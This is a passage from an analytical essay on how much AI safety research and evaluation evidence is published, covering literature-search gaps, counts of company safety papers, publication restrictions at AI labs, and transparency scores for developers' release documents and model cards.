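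The review's selection rules affected these percentages. It excluded grey literature, workshop papers and books. It allowed "credible industry publications", which is hard to reconcile with excluding grey literature, but at most six of the 112 studies are something other than journal, conference or arXiv papers. When a conference paper had a longer journal version, the review kept only the journal version, which raised the share of journals. It also scored every study for quality, partly by where it had appeared, and dropped 11 with low scores. The result is a useful measure of academic writing about safety cases, but it cannot show how many safety cases companies have written, published or kept private.

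An older study gives a similar picture for the whole field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. Of the documents they identified, 47.7% were conference papers and 39.9% were journal articles, and their breakdown has no separate category for preprints. But they stress that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached a peer-reviewed outlet and appeared instead as preprints or in blogs and their comments. They also mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. The problem of unpublished safety research therefore predates the current frontier developers.

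### Why searches miss documents

The safety-case review shows how poorly keyword searches can work. A search of four digital libraries returned 1,235 papers, and following citations from nine known papers added another 807. Only 41 of the 123 studies that remained after screening came from the database search. The other 82 came from following citations, either from the nine starting papers or from those 41. A review based on keywords alone would apparently have missed most of the relevant work, even though "safety case" is a fairly distinctive term.

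Seven papers were later added by hand. The search had missed some because they used older vocabulary, and others because they were not in the databases. Better search terms could find the first group but not the second. System cards are usually missing from the databases too, because companies publish them on their own websites.

Search terms can exclude a whole topic. Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until 90% of the results were relevant, but set no target for the share of all relevant papers they found. For some topics, such as verifying that a system meets its specification, they could not find a query that gave relevant enough results, so they left those topics out, though there may have been many papers on them. They also found few papers on reward hacking (a system exploiting flaws in how people score it) and suggested that decisions not to publish might partly explain this.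 A low count can mean that nobody does the work, that people describe it in unexpected words, or that they keep it private.

Each review also leaves out work published after its search closed. *AI Safety for Everyone* closed its search in November 2023 but is dated 2025, and by then it was already missing the steep growth in safety papers at the main conferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out on 3 February 2026, only about two months after its search closed.

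The studies themselves take time to appear, and this delay comes on top of the review's own. Three works in the first 300 references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appear both as a preprint or company report and in a peer-reviewed version, so one can compare the dates:

| Work | First version | Peer-reviewed version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 8 months |
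| Audit of the licences of training datasets | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 months |
| Forecast of when training data will run out | November 2022 | July 2024 | 20 months |

Three papers are too few for an average, and all of them did get through peer review in the end.

Preprints avoid the wait for peer review, but running an experiment and writing it up still takes time. A trial of whether AI helps novices with biology laboratory work ran in mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared the same month but could not include them because its cut-off was December 2025. The trial is evidence about the models of mid-2025, and developers had already released newer ones by the time the results came out.

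### Estimating how many documents a search missed

A reviewer can estimate the number of missing documents by doing two separate searches and checking how much they overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

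For documents, let n₁ be the number that the first search finds, n₂ the number that the second finds, and m the number that both find. The first search found m of the n₂ documents in the second, so its recall is about m / n₂. By definition, its recall is also n₁ / N, where N is the total number of documents. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search finds 200 documents, another finds 150, and 60 are in both (invented numbers). Then N is 200 × 150 / 60, or 500. The two searches together found 290 different documents, so they missed about 210. The size of the overlap depends partly on chance, and the usual approximation gives a 95% range for N of roughly 420 to 580.

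This range is only valid if the searches are independent, meaning that a document found by one search is no more likely than other documents to be found by the second. Literature searches often aren't independent. If both use similar keywords, they will find the same easy-to-find papers and miss the same hard-to-find ones. If this raises the overlap from 60 to 100 documents, the estimate falls to 300, although the true total is still 500.

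Errors in matching raise the estimate instead. The audit in the table above has different titles as a preprint and as a journal article, so a program that compares titles might count the two versions as separate works. If such errors reduce the overlap from 60 to 50, the estimate rises to 600.

A keyword search and a citation search would make a better pair than two keyword searches, because they miss papers for different reasons. *AI Safety for Everyone* and the safety-case review both used this combination, but neither reports how many papers both searches found. *AI Safety for Everyone* gives its totals after removing duplicates. The safety-case review gives a count of 264 removed items, which combines duplicates with editorials, keynotes and papers without named authors. If future reviews reported the overlap separately, readers could at least roughly estimate how many papers the searches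 missed.

Even two independent searches would not help with documents that neither can reach. Let R be the number of documents that the searches could find, and H the number of hidden ones, such as internal company reports. Suppose the first search finds a fraction p₁ of the reachable documents and the second finds a fraction p₂. Then

n₁ = p₁R, n₂ = p₂R and m = p₁p₂R

Putting these into the formula gives

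n₁ × n₂ / m = (p₁R × p₂R) / (p₁p₂R) = R

The estimate does not depend on H. In the example, R is 500, p₁ is 40% and p₂ is 30%. If companies also hold 300 internal reports, the true total is 800, but the searches still find 200 and 150 documents, with 60 in common, so the estimate is still 500. It would also be 500 if companies held 3,000 internal reports.

A search limited to journals and conferences won't find system cards, but a reviewer can add them to R by also searching the developers' websites, so they are not hidden in this sense. An internal report becomes part of R only if someone releases it.

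## What AI companies publish as research papers and blog posts

AI companies release some of their safety research as papers and some as posts on their own websites. They choose which results to write up, so a count of these papers and posts reflects their publication policies as well as their research. Two groups have counted the papers, and one researcher has counted titles on company websites.

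### 80 papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if it was relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse, and if it either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. They went through the websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv titles for safety terms.

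Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from three companies over 31 months. Of these, 31 are about training models with human feedback, 19 about interpretability and 10 about robustness. Only nine are about safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, but the count includes only papers, and developers usually report such tests in system cards.

The search also missed some papers. It found none on multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact), although DeepMind had published a set of tests for cooperation between agents. The rules excluded some of DeepMind's work because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website did not link to it, or the title lacked the required keywords. The first version of the study also omitted relevant arXiv papers because of an error in the code, which the researchers corrected in September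 2024.

Delaney and colleagues stress that unpublished work could change their results. Companies can keep research private for commercial or security reasons, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private because much of it concerns attacks, so the count of 10 robustness papers may understate the work in that area more than the count of 19 does for interpretability.

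To allow for this, they also considered how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. For example, companies have little commercial reason to build model organisms, which are simple models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Evidence that a company knew of a danger could even make it more likely to lose a negligence case. This analysis may help predict which topics companies neglect, but it cannot show how many results they have kept private.

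### A larger count with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025, and added Microsoft, Meta and six American universities. It also included policy research, work on bias, and research on what happens after people start using a product, all of which Delaney and colleagues had left out.

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, the index of scholarly work that Gringras and Salahshoor also used. Strauss and colleagues searched its titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing the earlier study's data. They included research blog posts from these two companies but excluded system cards. In total, they collected 9,439 papers on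 generative AI, which produces text or images.

A paper then had to contain at least one of 23 words or phrases, such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "trust". About half did. A language model classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. It then sorted the 1,178 papers into eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or post-deployment risks.

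For most of their analysis, the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this count, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI (17%) are safety and reliability research, compared with 438 of the universities' 3,578 (12%).

| Company | Generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | Share of the company total |
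|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 63% |
| Microsoft | 369 | 24% |
| Meta | 64 | 4% |
| OpenAI | 64 | 4% |
| Anthropic | 62 | 4% |

Claims about "company research" based on these data are therefore mostly about Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only 8% of the papers. Meta's true share is probably higher than the data show, because the researchers did not collect papers from its website.

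OpenAI and Anthropic publish few but influential papers. In safety and reliability research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. But citations mostly measure how useful other researchers find a paper, not how much safety evidence it contains.

### What the 4% measures

The study's best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers deal with high-risk areas of deployment, compared with 6% of university papers. These figures don't separate research on models before release from research after release, because most of the study's eight categories, such as interpretability or privacy and security, can include both. Each paper could also have only one category, and several papers on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user) were placed in alignment or other categories rather than post-deployment risks.

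The 4% comes from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts for eight topics:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety research, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
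| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

The company column adds up to 70, but Strauss and colleagues give a total of 67, presumably because some papers match two topics. The 4% is 67 divided by 1,527. Strauss and colleagues do not break the topics down by company.

A keyword search is a rough way to find research on deployment. It includes laboratory tests of hallucinations even if nobody outside the laboratory ever used the model, and it misses studies of real chatbot conversations if their titles and abstracts contain none of the listed words. Only 18% of the finance papers are safety research by the study's own classification, so many of the others presumably just build or test models for financial work.

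The 4% is also a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a post by the AI Disclosures Project, which produced the study, confuses all these papers with safety papers. It states that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs address only pre-release concerns, which the study does not support.

The last column of the table allows a rough estimate of the figure the post seems meant to report. If safety research makes up the same share of company papers on each topic as of the two groups' papers combined, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers, or 12%, match one of the eight topics. That share is three times the published figure but still small.

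Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to identify which testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with issues after release, such as by studying users or monitoring a live system. This gave a share of 15% to 35%, though the models left many papers unclassified. Deployment research therefore makes up about 4% of all generative AI papers, 12% of all safety papers or 15–35% of evaluation papers, though these figures also depend on how one identifies it.

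The general complaint still seems right to me when one looks at the counts themselves.

Only four papers in the database cover content moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful requests and answers. None of the behavioural papers covers addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families have sued a chatbot company over these issues. Such research needs the companies' chat logs and incident reports, which outsiders can rarely access.

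*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version published in the journal *IEEE Access*. Its abstract gives the same totals and end date, March 2025, so the data were at least nine months old at publication.

### Titles on company websites

Lennart Finke made a smaller and more recent count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). He collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model to estimate from the titles how likely each work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety work changed over time.

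The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The data are thin for such a conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one title can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. It can also be hard to guess a post's subject from its title, as with Anthropic's safety posts *Activation Oracles* and *Putting up Bumpers*. Finke himself warned that papers in DeepMind's index are not equivalent to posts on a company's blog, and that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal.

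A reader then pointed out a larger problem. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, and Finke had apparently collected posts only from the main research page. The reader gave a list of 15 examples compiled by a language model, including the results of a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. At least one entry, announcements of a fellowship programme, is hardly research, but Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

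Nearly every post on the alignment site is about safety, so including a missing post would nearly always add one to both the safety count and the total. In an invented example, the main page had 20 posts in an early year, 14 of them about safety, and 40 in a later year, 16 of them about safety. The safety share on the main page falls from 70% to 40%. The table shows how the share changes if we add an alignment site that had no posts in the early year and some in the later one.

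| Missing posts in the later year | Safety posts | All posts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| 15 | 31 | 55 | 56% |
| 40 | 56 | 80 | 70% |

In this example, 15 missing posts account for about half of the fall and 40 account for all of it. Whether missing posts explain the real fall depends on how many there are and when they appeared, because adding posts from the early years would raise the early share too. Several of the listed examples date from 2025, which suggests that the omission exaggerated the fall. Measuring by how much would require adding the missing posts and repeating the analysis.

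Even on the original figures, a falling share of safety posts does not necessarily mean less safety research. In the invented example, the number of safety posts on the main page rises from 14 to 16 while their share drops by 30 percentage points.

### Whether publications can show the share of safety work

Another reader objected that no count of publications could answer Finke's question. This reader cared about how much of a company's work on its most advanced language models concerns safety, and companies publish little of their work on these models. They are more willing to publish research in other sciences. DeepMind does a lot of research in other sciences, so the share of its publications that concerns safety looks lower than it would for a company that works only on language models.

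Finke asked whether better filtering of public data would solve the problem. He had never worked at a frontier developer, but he would have expected outsiders to see at least the successful results after about six months. The reader replied that one would need non-public data, because frontier developers rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish useful safety work.

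The objection is easy to put into a formula. Let s be the true share of a company's research that is about safety, a the fraction of its safety research that it publishes, and b the fraction of its other research that it publishes. The share that outsiders see is

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Safety's share of a company's published research matches its share of all the company's research only if the company publishes safety projects and other projects at the same rate. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 of them about safety, and publishes 80% of the safety projects but 10% of the others. Outsiders see 16 safety projects and 8 others, so safety seems to make up 67% of the research. If the company later publishes 30% of its other projects, with no change in the research itself, outsiders see 16 safety projects and 24 others, and the apparent share drops to 40%.

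Finke's reply would justify his method only if companies eventually published their safety and capabilities successes at similar rates. That seems unlikely, because a method that improves a model is worth more to a company if its competitors do not have it.

However, only a, the published fraction of safety research, matters for a count of safety evidence. If a company published every safety result and kept all its capabilities research secret, Finke's percentage would be far too high, but no safety evidence would be missing. Measuring how much is missing requires knowing what happens to safety results inside the company, and most public information on that comes from staff.

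### Rules on what researchers may publish

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today.

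According to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In that answer, DeepMind confirmed the policy changes but didn't say how many papers they would delay or stop.

A six-month embargo before the first version would add to the delay from peer review. The three works compared earlier would have taken 14 to 26 months to reach a journal or conference, instead of 8 to 20.

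Embargoed papers are eventually published. A more serious claim is that DeepMind held back research because of what it found. *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, a Sherwood News article, summarises a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is accurate, the published papers are a biased sample. For example, researchers might run 20 tests and get 10 reassuring results and 10 worrying ones. If the company publishes all the reassuring results but only 2 of the worrying ones, 83% of the published results are reassuring, compared with 50% of all the results.

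The accounts mostly concern competition and generative AI in general, so safety papers may be easier to publish than others. But Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand, and he doesn't say how many researchers told him this.

The drop in DeepMind's output may have begun earlier. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023 and suggest competition as a possible reason. But Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably fewer, and the universities presumably had no such policy. Part of the drop could come from the OpenAlex data, for example if OpenAlex was slow to add recent papers.

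Meta made a similar change in 2025 at FAIR, its laboratory for fundamental AI research. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, by Huang and Weinberg, cites two people who said the laboratory's work now had to pass an additional review before publication. Some employees felt this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, reportedly considered stepping down, partly over a separate appointment. FAIR is not mainly a safety group, so the effect on safety evidence could be small.

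Four people told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

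People had complained about publishing at OpenAI before this. When Miles Brundage, later first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left the company in 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to face problems over research they wanted to publish.

Most of these accounts come from anonymous or former staff, who may have grievances, and several of the articles repeat the same original report. They are reasonable evidence that companies review and sometimes delay research, but none gives the number of safety papers a company has refused to release. A company could disclose that number without revealing secrets by reporting how many safety papers its staff submitted for internal review each year and how many it approved, though these figures would not include results that nobody wrote up.

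## Developers' release documents compared with outside evaluations

Counts of company papers and posts leave out system cards and other documents that developers publish with a new model. Reuel and colleagues collected such documents for 186 foundation model releases by 54 developers and compared them with what outsiders published about the same field. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other products can build on.

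The comparison covers seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental effects, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

Reuel and colleagues counted everything a developer published at one launch as one report. They then added 248 sources published after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of these and developers wrote 17. In the remaining 20, developers tested both their own models and other companies'.

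### What a score means

Annotators gave each report a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. The examples below are invented.

| Score | What the report contains | Example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or only a general remark | "We believe AI should be fair." |
| 1 | A vague mention of a test or problem | "We checked the model for bias." |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model gave stereotyped answers to 8% of the questions on a bias benchmark." |
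| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The same result, with the questions, the scoring rule and the groups that the test leaves out |

On the two cost topics, a report can score 1 by stating only the hardware and the training time, because a reader could estimate the cost from them.

The scores measure detail rather than quality. A test that the report describes fully gets a 3, and one that the developer only mentions gets a 1, regardless of how well either was designed. The annotators applied the scale fairly consistently. Two people independently scored 390 items, gave the same score to 333 of them (85%), and differed by more than one point on only 15.

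### The gap between 0.77 and 2.64

Developers' reports average 0.77 and outside evaluations average 2.64. Developers describe their tests less thoroughly than outsiders do, but most of the gap comes from how the study scores information that a report leaves out.

Each of the 186 release reports has a score for all seven topics, for a total of 1,302. Of these, 873 (67%) are zeros for topics the report does not cover. Outside evaluations apparently have scores only for the topics they examine. The study has 1,388 outside scores for sensitive content, 154 for environmental cost and none for moderation labour. These numbers would be equal if every outside source had a score for every topic. A university group that studies only bias therefore gets one score, while a developer that reports only on bias gets one score and six zeros.

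The developers' average is thus a product of two things:

average = share of topics covered × average detail when covered

For release reports this is about 0.33 × 1.7, or 0.56. The outsiders' 2.64 measures only the detail.

The 0.56 also resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper. Its headline average is 0.77, but its averages for release reports are 0.77 for academic developers, 0.56 for both companies and non-profits, and 0.36 for government bodies. Most of the releases come from companies, so these figures cannot average to 0.77. The published totals imply that the headline figure also includes results that developers released later, and that it matches the academic figure by coincidence.

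| Scores included | Average detail |
|---|---|
| Release reports, all seven topics | 0.56 |
| All developers' results, as published | 0.77 |
| Release reports, only topics they cover | 1.7 |
| Developers' later results | 2.0–2.2 |
| Outside evaluations, as published | 2.64 |

Only the second and last figures appear in the paper in this form. The others are derived from its tables, and the figure for later results is a range because two of those tables give slightly different counts of them.

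The fairest comparison is probably between the developers' average of 1.7 and the outside average of 2.64. Even this is slightly unfair to developers, because about half of the outside scores are for sensitive content and few are for financial cost, on which everyone scores low. With the same mix of topics as the outside scores, the developers' average would be about 1.85, leaving a gap of roughly 0.8 points instead of nearly 1.9.

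Part of the remaining difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They used a search tool to find outside papers and kept only the peer-reviewed ones. They also added leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score) and papers that team members suggested. Reviewers expect a paper to explain its methods, so a sample of peer-reviewed papers will naturally score well for detail. Reuel and colleagues applied no such filter to the developers' documents, which included blog posts and press releases. Including outside blog posts would probably lower the outsiders' average.

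Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for year, country, openness and type of organisation. On six topics, it estimates that developers' odds of a higher score are between 9 and 106 times lower than outsiders'. But the model uses the same scores, including the zeros, so it cannot correct for the unequal treatment of developers' and outsiders' silence. Reuel and colleagues also say the gap holds on all seven topics, but moderation labour has no outside scores, and the estimate for that topic is close to zero and very uncertain.

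Another way to treat both sides alike is to count silence as zero for outsiders too. The paper does this in its averages for individual developers:

| Developer | Its own release reports | Outside evaluations of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.11 |
| Cohere | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.66 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| EuroLLM (European research project) | 0.71 | 0.29 |

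Outside evaluations are the better source for well-known developers, but for G42 and EuroLLM the developers' own reports are better. The comparison favours outsiders because it counts a topic as covered if any outsider examined it. Anthropic's models have 101 outside scores for sensitive content, while G42's model has one.

### How much of the public evidence comes from outsiders

The same data give a rough estimate of how much of the published evidence on these topics comes from developers and how much from outside evaluators, which the paper does not cover. The table leaves out zeros so that cases where a developer reported nothing do not count as results. The last column also takes developers' later results into account.

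| Topic | Release reports that cover it | Their average detail | Outside scores | Outsiders' share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 2.1 | 465 | 83% |
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 1.8 | 1,388 | 88% |
| Unequal performance | 65 (35%) | 2.1 | 386 | 79% |
| Environmental cost | 77 (41%) | 1.6 | 154 | 59% |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 1.6 | 162 | 75% |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 1.2 | 164 | 65% |
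| Moderation labour | 15 (8.06%) | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |

Outsiders supplied about 81% of the results overall but wrote only about half of the 434 sources, partly because a single leaderboard or paper can report separate scores for many models. These scores are not equally useful, since the hundredth outside test of whether a popular model produces offensive content probably adds less than the first test of an obscure model.

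The outside sources counted in the 81% include leaderboards, so the figure is not the share of evidence in peer-reviewed papers. It also excludes preprints by outsiders, except any that team members added by hand, so outsiders' true share of the public evidence could be higher.

Moderation labour is especially hard to evaluate from outside. Outsiders can test a model for bias by sending it thousands of prompts, but its answers don't reveal who labelled the training data or what those people earned. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mention the subject. Environmental impact and financial costs are also partly hidden. Outsiders can estimate the energy use of a model they can run themselves, but estimates of training costs usually depend on details from the developer, such as the amount of computing power it used.

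### What developers have stopped reporting

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental cost has declined. Combining their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of releases, gives these yearly scores for release reports:

| Year | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
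| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The average for environmental cost fell steeply. The average for bias fell by a smaller amount and less regularly. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 1.09, the highest since early 2023, though that figure covers only 11 releases.

Yearly averages can also fall because new developers enter the field and report little, even if no developer changes its habits. To account for this, Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same developer. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Trends at Google and Anthropic were similar. So at least part of the decline comes from established companies reporting less.

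Some results come out months after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results followed a year and a half later. Google and Mistral published environmental figures for two of their models between six and eighteen months after release. By then many customers had already chosen a model.

### The reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about these gaps. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but their list includes two academics and one person from a civil society organisation. Of the other seven, five work at for-profit companies and two at non-profits.

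Several reasons concern reputation. One company employee said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another called the environment a touchy subject and said companies do not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything". Fear of embarrassment can also lead to more testing. An academic said companies worry that offensive output could damage their reputation, but see less of this risk in bias or unequal performance. This fits the scores, in which sensitive content is the topic release reports cover most often.

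Other reasons are commercial or practical. The employee who spoke of downplaying bias said that companies often run evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by law. Interviewees also complained of too few staff and a lack of good tests, especially for privacy and labour. A developer needs to know where its data centre is to estimate environmental impact from energy use, and one interviewee said that some computing providers will not disclose even the postcode.

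The reason matters because a company has a hidden result if it ran a test and disliked the answer, but not if it never ran one for lack of a good test. An optional section of the interview guide included a question about internal evaluations that the company had not reported, but the paper gives no tally of the answers. Ten people recruited through the researchers' contacts could not have given a reliable estimate anyway. One interviewee said that sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation" at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies' release reports average only about 1.3 on that topic, so if the interviewee is right, the companies keep much of the detail internal.

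### Tests for dangerous capabilities

None of these results concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports on these dangers from AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them as off topic. They also had no category for developers' own tests of this kind, so even a long company report on weapons and cyberattacks would not raise its score on any of the seven topics.

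The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to these subjects. Researchers from Stanford and other universities use it to score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies. Ten of the indicators concern a model's risks and the safeguards that the developer builds into it. Several of them, alongside the equivalent ones for capabilities, show how much detail outsiders get:

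| What the company publishes | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability test results, at release | 12 |
| Risk test results, at release | 4 |
| Names of outside parties it contracted to test risks | 5 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

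AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI are the four companies that published risk results at release, and only IBM let others repeat its tests. Google is not one of the four, although it had the highest average in the study of social impacts. The indicator counts only results released with the model, so a company that publishes them a few weeks later gets no point.

Requiring that anyone can repeat a test is reasonable for most topics but problematic for weapons, because published prompts could help an attacker and developers could train their next model on them. A company that loses a point for reproducibility is therefore not necessarily hiding a bad result.

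### The fall from 58 to 40

The Index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but the two years' scores are hard to compare.

The indicators changed the most. Only 9 of the 100 are the same as in 2024, while 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Wan and colleagues also deliberately made some of them harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point by loosely describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could easily lose points.

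The index also covered different companies in 2025. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which helps run the project, four of the 13 were new: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. Of the nine companies with scores in both years, seven fell and two rose, so the newcomers explain only part of the drop.

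Finally, companies cooperated less. In 2024 every company in the Index wrote its own transparency report, often including previously unpublished information. In 2025 only 7 of the 23 companies that the team contacted agreed to write one (30%, down from 74%), and the team compiled reports for six others from public sources. Mistral, which lost 37 points, was among those that stopped writing their own. The score therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into the Index. After seeing their initial 2025 scores, companies gained an average of 9.71 points by clarifying or adding to their disclosures.

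A company withholding information it used to publish is a better sign of decline, because this evidence does not depend on how the indicators changed. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had the third-highest score that year.

Wan and colleagues also tested how much researchers miss when they search companies' websites. For the six companies without reports of their own, they had an AI agent search separately from the human team. On average, the agent found relevant information on 13 of the 100 indicators that the humans had missed, and it missed information on 8 that the humans had found. Experts still had to check the agent's findings, because some only looked relevant. Even so, a careful manual search evidently overlooks a fair amount of public material. The study of social impacts also relied on manual searches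 of developers' websites, so some of its zeros may have the same cause.

### Safety sections in 100 model cards

Most developers are much smaller than the companies in the Index, and many publish their models on the website Hugging Face, with a model card for each. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 of these cards and reports that over 90% describe the model's architecture, but safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half.

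Their figures only partly support this. Roughly 65% of the cards include something on safety evaluation and 60% on bias and fairness. Of the categories with a reported figure, only interpretability, at about 20%, is below half. Interpretability is useful for research, but its absence from a card is less worrying than the absence of safety tests. The stronger finding is that cards often mention safety, bias and limitations without describing them in any detail.

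Readers comparing the cards also have to find the relevant part of each one. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A program that looked only for the heading "Safety evaluation" would miss many of the results.

They also built an automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on whether each topic is detailed, mentioned or absent. Running it on 50 models cost less than $3. The system weights topics by importance. Deception, hallucinations and child safety are each worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50, and the models lost 148, 124 and 116 of these points respectively. Documentation on whether a model deceives people was therefore missing or thin for most of them. These results could be wrong if the language models doing the voting share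 the same mistakes or if the search missed the right documents.

Mamirov and colleagues scored the leading companies much higher on this scale, giving xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic around 80%. Yet xAI tied for last place in the Transparency Index, and all three of its releases in the study of social impacts scored zero on every topic. Anthropic came fourth in the Index but scored slightly below the company average on social impacts.

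The three projects' results differ partly because they looked at different models and documents. The Index scored xAI's Grok 3, for example, while Mamirov and colleagues describe the documentation of the later Grok 4.1. The choice of topics probably matters more. The automated system gives almost half of its weight to dangerous uses and safety tests, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Grok 4.1's documentation concentrates on these subjects, and Anthropic's covers them at length. A release document can therefore be one of the fullest public sources on cyberattacks or deception and contain nothing on energy use or the people who labelled the data.

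## One system card in detail: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

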